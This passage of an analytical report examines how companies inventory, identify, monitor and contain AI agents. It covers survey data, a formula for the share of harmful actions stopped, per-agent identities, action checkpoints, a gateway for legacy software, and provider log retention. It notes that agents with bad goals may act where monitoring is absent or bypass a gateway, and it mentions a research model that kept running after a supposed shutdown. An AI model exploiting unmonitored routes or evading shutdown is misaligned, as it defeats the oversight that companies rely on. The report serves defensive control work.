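That is a large group, but not all of these companies are wrong. A company can find accounts without watching how they are used, and one that scans for new accounts every night may have good reason to be confident. The gap measures how many companies lack one kind of evidence for their belief. To find out how many are mistaken, somebody would have to search their systems and compare the results with their lists.

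The closest thing to such a comparison is another survey, Cloud Security Alliance (2026), which reported in April that 82 per cent of organisations had unknown AI agents in their environments. If this figure and Delinea's 82 per cent held for the same organisations, at least 64 per cent would both be very confident of finding machine identities and have agents they hadn't known about. Some of those agents might have had no access to production systems, so the confidence could still be partly justified. The two surveys also used different samples, but if both results are typical, many confident companies are probably wrong.

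Sincere confidence can be wrong, as OpenAI's staff found in July when a research model they thought they had shut down was still running. Delinea's data suggest how a well-informed manager could become overconfident. Fewer than a third of organisations consistently enforce security requirements when these conflict with business speed. About a quarter grant exceptions case by case, and another quarter temporarily disable controls or grant permanent privileges. A manager who knows the policy but not the exceptions would honestly describe the company as well controlled.

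The same gap may exist for intervention. In Baron's survey, 64 per cent of respondents were moderately or very confident that they could quickly revoke a misbehaving agent's access. When Okta asked how long this would take, 26 per cent said minutes, which would still have been too slow at PocketOS. Okta also reports that 55 per cent said within hours, but it is unclear whether that figure includes the 26 per cent.

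SANS asked about attacks on accounts, which most companies have more experience of handling. It found that 68 per cent of organisations detect such attacks within 24 hours and 55 per cent contain them in that time, so about one in five of those that detect an attack within a day take longer than a day to contain it.

### How far to trust the figures

Aembit, Delinea, Okta, Gravitee and IBM all sell products that address the problems their surveys find. This gives them a reason to choose alarming questions and headlines, though it doesn't mean they invented the answers. Baron's 68 per cent is one example, because a chart of the same answers could equally be titled "32 per cent can distinguish agents from people very clearly".

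Independent research can have the same fault. The *SANS 2026 ITDR Report* (Greene, 2026) states that sponsors had no role in the survey's design, data collection or analysis. SANS says that 92 per cent of organisations fail to rotate (regularly replace) most of their machine credentials every 90 days. But according to Infosecurity Magazine, only 59 per cent rotate fewer than half and 15 per cent don't know, which leaves about 26 per cent that rotate at least half. The 92 per cent seems to be everyone except the 8 per cent who rotate more than three-quarters.

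The surveys' samples are a bigger problem than their headlines. People choose whether to answer an online survey about agents' identities, and those who do are probably more interested in the subject than average. They may work at companies with better controls, or may have answered because they have seen problems. Delinea excluded organisations that weren't using AI, so its results can't be generalised to all companies. IBM's sample isn't random either, and Emerging Europe notes that the researchers think it over-represents companies with more mature security.

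Aembit, Strata and the security company Zenity each commissioned a survey from the Cloud Security Alliance. Zenity's is *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026). The Alliance may have reached many of the same people each time, so the three surveys don't independently confirm one another.

The terms used in these surveys are also imprecise. In Baron's survey, 63 per cent of respondents agreed that different teams in their own organisation describe AI agents inconsistently. If colleagues can't agree on what an agent is, a technology chief's estimate of how many are monitored can't be very precise. Gravitee's finding that 88 per cent of firms had "experienced or suspected" an incident with an agent is vaguer still, because it counts suspected and confirmed incidents together, regardless of severity.

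The UK government has no product to sell, so its survey is a useful check. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office, covers 2,112 businesses. The research firm Ipsos selected them at random and surveyed them between August and December 2025. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026) calls the survey an important source of evidence.

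| Practice | All UK businesses | Large UK businesses (250 or more staff) |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict administrator rights | 73% | 96% |
| Keep a list of critical assets | 29% | 70% |
| Have a formal plan for responding to incidents | 25% | 76% |
| Review the security risks of immediate suppliers | 15% | 48% |

Most UK businesses are very small, so the column for large ones is the better comparison with the vendors' surveys. That column covers only 155 businesses, so its 70 per cent figure has a margin of error of at least 7 percentage points. Even so, about three in ten large businesses have no list of their most important systems, and a business without one is unlikely to have a complete list of its agents. The vendors are therefore probably right that weak inventories are common.

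About 31 per cent of businesses in the survey were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and 24 per cent of those had security practices for its risks. Some were only considering AI and may have had no AI risks to manage yet. The survey had no questions about agents, so it can't confirm Baron's 43 per cent or Gravitee's 47 per cent.

User monitoring is uncommon too. The detailed results show that 33 per cent of businesses do it, though the summary gives 30 per cent. Old software comes up only in the interviews that accompanied the survey. One large manufacturer said its machines depend on software too old to meet Cyber Essentials, the government's basic security standard.

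These answers are also self-reported, and respondents don't always know the facts about their own company. More than a fifth of businesses didn't know whether they had insurance against cyberattacks, even though Ipsos had asked for the person most responsible for cybersecurity. It would be unwise to treat any of the survey figures as accurate to within 10 percentage points, but the conditions they describe are clearly common among companies that use agents.

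### What these conditions do to a monitor

The first share in the earlier formula, *k*, covered harmful actions by agents the firm knows about. It has to be slightly stricter here, because a firm can know about an agent and still not monitor it:

share stopped = share under monitoring × share recorded × share flagged × share stopped in time

As before, each share applies only to the actions remaining after the previous one. The table compares a clean test, in which the monitor flags 90 per cent of harmful actions, with a company where monitored agents take only 47 per cent of harmful actions.

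| Case | Under monitoring | Recorded | Flagged | Stopped in time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean test | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 90% |
| Company with patchy controls | 0.47 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 24% |
| Same company, better monitor | 0.47 | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.7 | 26% |
| Same company, wider coverage | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 45% |

Only the 0.47 comes from a survey, Gravitee's. The rest are assumptions, including the improvements to 0.99 and 0.9.

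If agents at the company attempt 1,000 harmful actions, unmonitored agents carry out 530 of them. Of the other 470, the company's systems fail to record 94 properly, the monitor misses 38, and staff respond too late to 101. Staff stop the remaining 237, or about 24 per cent of all attempts. Even a perfect monitor would raise that only to about 26 per cent, because the monitor's mistakes account for the fewest failures.

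The assumed 0.8 for recording may be too high. In the Strata survey, 45 per cent of organisations had end-to-end tracing of agent sessions, and 28 per cent could reliably trace agents' actions in all their environments. These figures count organisations rather than actions, so they can't directly replace the 0.8 in the formula, but they give little reason to think that four-fifths of actions are well recorded.

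The 0.7 figure for stopping is harder to judge, because it is far too high for instant deletions and perhaps too low for runaway spending. Requiring approval beforehand would raise it, and 53 per cent of the organisations in Baron's survey have a person approve or review sensitive actions.

The result depends a good deal on the assumptions. If the share recorded is 0.5 and the share stopped in time is 0.3, the company stops about 6 per cent of harmful actions. If those shares are 0.95 and 0.9, it stops about 36 per cent. Without wider coverage, it can't stop more than 47 per cent, even if everything else works perfectly.

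The comparison between the two improvements is much more reliable than the results, because it does not depend on the values of the two assumed shares. Raising coverage from 0.47 to 0.9 multiplies the result by 1.9, and raising flagging from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 1.1. So a company that doubts every figure in the table except its own low coverage should still extend coverage before it buys a better monitor.

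This holds only if the other shares stay the same, and a more sensitive monitor could easily change one of them. To flag 99 per cent of harmful actions, the company may have to accept many more false alarms, which take up responders' time. If the share of flagged actions that responders stop in time falls from 0.7 to below about 0.64, the company ends up worse off. Wider coverage also produces more alerts, but that share would have to fall to about 0.37 to cancel the benefit.

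### Counting agents instead of actions

Gravitee's 47 per cent is a share of agents, whereas the formula uses a share of harmful actions. The two shares are equal only if monitored and unmonitored agents cause harm at the same rate. That is unlikely, since a company may monitor its riskiest agents first, or the unmonitored agents may be those that employees set up without review.

Suppose a company has 100 agents and monitors 47 of them, and each unmonitored agent attempts *m* times as many harmful actions as a monitored one. The share of harmful actions under monitoring is then

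47 ÷ (47 + 53*m*)

| Harmful actions per unmonitored agent, compared with a monitored one | Harmful actions under monitoring | Share stopped (other shares as before) |
|---|---|---|
| One-third as many | 73% | 37% |
| The same | 47% | 24% |
| Three times as many | 23% | 11% |
| Ten times as many | 8% | 4% |

Each of the four companies could truthfully report in a survey that it monitors 47 per cent of its agents. The lower rows matter most for AI control, because an agent with bad goals has reason to act where nobody is monitoring.

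The top row shows what a company can gain by choosing the right agents to monitor. If only ten of its 100 agents can move money or delete data, monitoring those ten would cover most of the serious harm, although the company could report only 10 per cent coverage. A target such as "monitor 90 per cent of agents" could be counterproductive if staff meet it by adding the harmless agents, which are usually the easiest to connect.

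Another weakness of Gravitee's figure is that respondents could count only the agents they knew about. If a company knows about 80 per cent of its agents and monitors 47 per cent of those, its true coverage is about 38 per cent. With the other shares unchanged, the result falls from 24 to 19 per cent.

Averages across companies can mislead as well. The 47.1 per cent is apparently an average of each company's own percentage, so a firm with ten agents counts as much as one with hundreds. If one firm monitors all of its ten agents and another monitors 38 of its 190, the average of their percentages is 60 per cent, but together they monitor only 24 per cent of their agents.

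Bad conditions also tend to occur together, as do good ones, since a company that has lost track of its agents probably keeps poor logs too. Two companies might have the same monitor, which flags 90 per cent. If one has 0.9 for each of the other three shares, it stops 66 per cent of harmful actions. If the other has 0.5 for each, it stops 11 per cent. Putting their average of 0.7 into the formula gives 31 per cent, which is far from either company's result.

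A company can replace most of these averages with its own measurement. Without warning the people who respond to the monitor, it could have its listed agents attempt 20 harmless actions that ought to trigger it, such as paying one penny to an unapproved test account. The proportion that somebody stops in time estimates the product of the last three shares. With the assumed figures, that would be about ten of the 20. This result would be imprecise, since it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 27 to 73 per cent, but it would reflect the company's own logs and staff. The test can't measure the first share, because the company can't test agents that aren't on its list.

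## Proposals for agent identities and reliable records

A company can make more of its agents' actions visible to its monitor by giving each agent its own identity and putting a checkpoint between the agents and the systems they use. Security engineers relied on both ideas long before AI agents existed. Both require some support from existing systems, which a legacy program may be unable to provide.

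### A separate identity for each agent

People commonly hand agents their own passwords, according to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post of August 2026 from the US standards institute. Like the six cybersecurity agencies, the institute recommends a separate identity for each agent, and it wants that identity linked to the person or system that operates the agent. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, reviewed about 80 sources on how to achieve this. For the building-supplies firm's invoice agent, the most mature method would work roughly like this:

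1. An administrator registers the agent, names an employee as its owner and sets its permissions.
2. When the agent starts, a helper program beside it checks facts that the agent can't choose for itself, such as which software package it runs from and which machine it is on.
3. If these match the register, an identity service issues a credential that soon expires. The helper renews it for as long as the agent runs.
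4. When the agent contacts another system, each side proves its identity to the other, and the log names the invoice agent.
5. To withdraw access, the firm stops renewing the credential.

*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) describes a working version in which credentials last for minutes. If they last ten minutes, an agent that the firm cuts off at a random moment keeps its access for another five minutes on average. That is much better than a service account password that hasn't changed for years, but still too slow to stop a deletion like the one at PocketOS.

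Short-lived tokens also limit the damage from theft. Having the agent sign every request with a private key can make a stolen token useless, because the receiving system rejects any request that has the token but not the signature. The thieves in the Drift breach would then have needed the keys as well as the tokens. This helps only if the supplier stores the keys separately from the tokens, so that a thief who gets one does not also get the other.

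Recorded delegation is for coding agents that act under an engineer's name. The agent presents its own credential together with the engineer's token, and receives a new token that names both in separate fields. If the agent deletes a database, the log shows that it did so on the engineer's behalf, so investigators know that she did not type the command herself. This requires a logging system that can store both names, and an old program that stores one account name per entry will keep only one.

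Delegation becomes much harder when an agent passes part of its task to a second agent, which passes part of that to a third. Otsuka and colleagues find no production-ready standard that lets every system along the chain check which person authorised the work. The accepted principle is that each step may narrow the permissions but never widen them. To enforce this, a system has to determine whether "manage suppliers" in one product allows more than "edit vendor records" in another, and no shared vocabulary exists for comparing such permissions. Reid and colleagues add that when the agents belong to different organisations, no single organisation controls the whole chain.

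### Checking each action before it runs

A correctly identified agent can still do something harmful, so a checkpoint examines each action before it is carried out. The agent sends the proposed action to a separate program, including details such as the payee and the amount. The program checks these against the company's rules, then allows the action, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and records the decision.

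This raises *r* in the earlier formula, because the checkpoint has the details even if the system behind it logs nothing. It also raises *s*, because the money has not moved yet.

Oswal and Cadeddu argue that the checkpoint has to run outside the agent's process. If the check is part of the agent's software, the same team changes both in the same release, and one fault can disable both. Ordinary network rules run outside the agent but are too coarse. They can let an agent reach the payment system but can't restrict which payments it makes.

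Oswal and Cadeddu concede that checks inside the agent's process are enough if the agent has a short, fixed list of actions, works in one trusted setting, and will never have to prove to outsiders what it did. These conditions are not enough for AI control, because the agent may be working against the checks.

The record also needs protection from tampering. In both this design and the one Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested in *Auditable Agents*, each log entry contains a short code calculated from the previous entry, so altering an old entry breaks its link to the next one. Digital signatures make the chain hard to forge. Oswal and Cadeddu admit that an operator who controls both the database and the signing key could still rewrite the history, though anyone with an earlier copy could tell.

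A protected record can still be useless if it lacks the right field. Nian and colleagues point out that a check against a rule has three possible results: the agent complied, it broke the rule, or the record doesn't contain enough information to tell. If the building-supplies firm's rule is to pay only into accounts that appear on invoices, a log without account numbers can never show whether the agent complied, no matter how many payments it contains.

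### What the tests measured

Nian and colleagues report that an automated scan of the code of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings. The scanner rated 269 of them critical and put 134 in its highest confidence tier. About 64 per cent concerned tools that accept whatever the model sends without checking it.

The scan looked for security flaws, not missing logs. Nian and colleagues treat the flaws as indirect evidence of poor logging, arguing that a tool that accepts unchecked input can't produce trustworthy records. That is reasonable, but the scan didn't include ordinary software for comparison, so its 617 findings in six projects don't show whether agents' code is unusually insecure. At least one of the six, MLAgentBench, is a research benchmark rather than business software.

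They also timed a checkpoint called Aegis over 1,000 consecutive actions. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per action, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99 per cent of them, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. At the median delay, checking the roughly 1,800 actions that Opus 4.7 took before it reached a real company would have added about 15 seconds to a run of many hours.

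The automatic part of the check takes little time. The 8.3 milliseconds do not include waiting for a person, which would cause most of the delay. Aegis wrongly stopped six of 500 harmless actions, or 1.2 per cent. At that rate, an agent that takes 2,000 harmless actions a day would be stopped about 24 times a day. NIST shares the worry that frequent requests lead to careless approvals.

Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in the test. The researchers selected these attacks, and even if they had been a random sample, the true miss rate could still be about 6 per cent.

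Neither test involved an old company system. Nian and colleagues used open-source software and their own tools, and did not fully audit a working deployment. The scan does not show what a payment program from the 1980s records. The timing excludes the work needed to translate a request into such a program's format and find out what the program did with it.

### What the "Five Primitives" design adds

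Nian and colleagues mostly ask whether a record is good enough for an audit. Oswal and Cadeddu start by asking whether the company knows that the agent exists. They also ask what the agent is made of, because a company can identify an agent correctly and record everything it does without noticing that somebody has replaced one of its components.

The checkpoint cannot detect an agent that never contacts it. To find such agents, Oswal and Cadeddu propose comparing the company's code, its running programs and the credentials it has issued, and looking for mismatches, such as a running program with a credential that appears in no code. Their working system does not run this search yet. Their abstract lists discovery among the four parts they have built, but their more detailed status table marks it as partial. The design is therefore least complete on inventory, which was also a weakness at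 many companies in the surveys.

Both authors work at Aurite AI, which is developing the system, but they openly describe its drawbacks. The largest obstacle to adoption has been the helper program that every agent needs. A governed agent also takes several times as much code as an ungoverned one, although most of this code can be reused for the next agent. If the checkpoint fails, every agent that depends on it has to stop.

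They are also more cautious about speed than Nian and colleagues are. Entries in a signed chain have to follow one another, so requests from busy agents may have to wait. A test of 1,000 actions in a row might not show this.

The most useful warning comes from one of their own mistakes, a program that was supposed to verify the records but checked nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US government bodies NIST, NSA and CISA for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, includes validating monitors among its ten practices, and checkpoints need validating too.

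### A gateway for a program with one password

Suppose the building-supplies firm's accounting program accepts only one shared password from other programs, and its vendor will never change that. The firm can't give the agent its own identity inside the program, but it can put a gateway between the two. The gateway is a checkpoint, like the restricted connection suggested earlier for the old benefits program, and it also holds the password. Otsuka and colleagues describe similar "token vaults", which keep the real credential and give the agent only a reference to it.

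The agent identifies itself to the gateway with its own credential and asks to change a supplier's bank details. The gateway checks that this agent is allowed to make such a request and that the new account number appears on the invoice. It records the agent's name and the old and new details, then logs in with the shared password and makes the change. The accounting program needs no modification because it receives the same kind of request from the same account as before.

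In the earlier example, the gateway would have refused the change of bank details, so the £18,400 would not have gone to the wrong account.

| Assumption | What the gateway restores | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A list of the agents that use it | Agents that never contact it |
| Attribution | The name of the agent behind each request | The accounting program's own log, which still shows the shared account |
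| Visibility | Requests and replies, with their details | What the program does internally |
| Containment | A short list of permitted requests | Direct connections to the program |
| Intervention | A way to refuse one agent while other programs continue | Payments already sent |
| Transfer | The same rules and records in the test and in real use | Differences between the test copy and the real program |

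Direct connections are the biggest gap. To close it, the firm has to change the shared password and keep the new one inside the gateway, then redirect the three older programs through it. The import program has no maintainer, so perhaps nobody can redirect it. If that program has to keep the password, the firm can at least allow direct connections only from the machine it runs on.

The next table uses invented figures to show how much this matters. Of the harmful requests sent through the gateway, 95 per cent reach the monitor with complete details, the monitor flags 95 per cent of those, and the firm stops 95 per cent of the flagged ones. For direct connections, 30 per cent reach the monitor with complete details, the monitor flags the same share of those as before, and the firm stops half of the flagged ones.

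| Harmful requests that go through the gateway | Share of all harmful requests stopped |
|---|---|
| 100% | 86% |
| 90% | 79% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 21% |

The first column refers to harmful requests, not all traffic. A firm that sends 90 per cent of its ordinary traffic through the gateway could still be in the bottom row if an agent with bad goals finds a connection that bypasses it.

The firm can compare the gateway's log with the accounting program's log every night to look for actions that bypassed the gateway. A payment in the accounting program's log that matches no gateway request must have come by another route. If the import program makes a few such payments legitimately, somebody has to recognise them. The comparison would miss a direct change to bank details, because the accounting program logs only payments.

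The gateway's log does not cover steps that the program takes internally. If the agent asks the program to merge two records for the same supplier, for example, the program might decide which bank account the merged record keeps. The gateway would record only a permitted request and the reply "done". To catch such changes, the gateway could read the supplier's details again after every request and log any difference. For changes that happen overnight inside the program, the firm could export all bank details each morning and compare them with the previous day's. This would reveal a change before the next payment run, but not who caused it.

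The firm would also come to depend on the gateway. If it breaks, invoices can usually wait a day, but the rent may not. An emergency copy of the password would solve this but create another direct route that bypasses the gateway, so the firm would need to lock the copy away and change the password after each use.

Neither Nian and colleagues nor Oswal and Cadeddu report trying their designs on a program like this. A gateway would probably work, because the individual parts are familiar. The number of old connections a firm would find while installing it is much harder to predict.

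### When the provider may not keep the data

All of these records belong to the customer. The model's provider has another set, which includes what the agent read and wrote. But many banks, hospitals and law firms prefer zero data retention, under which the provider discards each exchange after analysing it.

Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention with its Claude Fable 5 model. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across several sessions and accounts, so a system that examines each exchange alone will miss it. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that customers objected. On 1 September 2026, the company announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

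Under this arrangement, the customer can store the data in its own cloud account and under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of it for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. They send any warning to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to look at it. The customer is responsible for providing staff to review the warnings, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

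This sends the warnings to people who know what the agent was supposed to be doing. A bank's security team can find out in minutes whether an employee authorised an unusual test. But *s* now depends on the customer, and if a company has no one on duty at night, its automated detector's alerts wait until morning.

When nobody at the provider reads the warnings, it is also harder to spot a problem that affects several customers. Anthropic's review of its tests at Irregular exposed the same fault for Google, Meta and OpenAI. If five customers each receive one puzzling alert about the same model, they may all dismiss it, while a person who saw all five would investigate. Customers could report such alerts to Anthropic, but they would have to recognise that the problem might be with the model.

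Customers also set their own retention periods, according to The Stack. A company that deletes the data after a week can't search it for a problem that takes months to discover, as Anthropic's January incident did.

The arrangement would probably not protect the building-supplies firm from its invoice agent. Anthropic mentions autonomous misbehaviour as one reason for the monitoring, but the signals it lists concern grave misuse, such as cyberattacks, which a payment to the wrong account does not resemble. The firm would still need its own monitor and its own record of what the agent did in the accounting program.

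Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention. By Anthropic's own argument, the company is then less able to detect misuse spread over several sessions at those customers. It presumably judged the risk acceptable for a few months, or thought it would otherwise lose the customers. OpenAI had announced a comparable system, Private Safety Processing, in August.

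### What real organisations have tried

Few of these designs have a public record of use. Anthropic developed its safeguards with more than 100 customers and published many endorsements from them before the phased rollout planned for that autumn. The endorsements are good evidence that large companies want the arrangement, but they don't show how much misuse it catches.

| Design | Use in real organisations | Main gap in the evidence |
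|---|---|---|
| Short-lived identities for agents | In production at Block, according to Otsuka and colleagues | No published effect on incidents |
| Delegation through several agents | Drafts only | No production-ready standard |
| Checkpoint with signed records | A few private pilots at Aurite AI's customers | No measured outcomes |
| Search for unknown agents | Built by Aurite AI but not running | Everything about its accuracy |
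| Gateway for a one-password program | No reported trial of the full design | How many direct connections remain |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Phased introduction from autumn 2026 | No published detection results |

The Block example, which Otsuka and colleagues call one of the first real-world validations, shows that a technology company can run such a system, but not that a firm with 30-year-old software could. Products may make such systems easier to try. For example, *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a platform that combines controls on running agents with optional hardware monitoring.

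NIST might eventually provide better evidence. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed in February that NIST's cybersecurity centre build and document an example using commercial products. The paper asked the public about much that was still unsettled, including how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, from the programme of the industry conference Identiverse.

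Progress since then has consisted mostly of published documents. NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines for protecting access tokens on 15 September, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October. On its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the NCCoE still described the demonstration as a potential project in mid-November and asked for comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.) The government itself has no unified system across agencies for establishing an agent's identity, according to Doug Cossa, an official quoted in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

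Booth and colleagues also limit the planned demonstration to the easier cases, agents inside an enterprise, where the organisation has more control over the agents and the systems they use. They leave external agents from untrusted sources for later. The demonstration would probably not cover an employee's unapproved assistant running on a supplier's computers.
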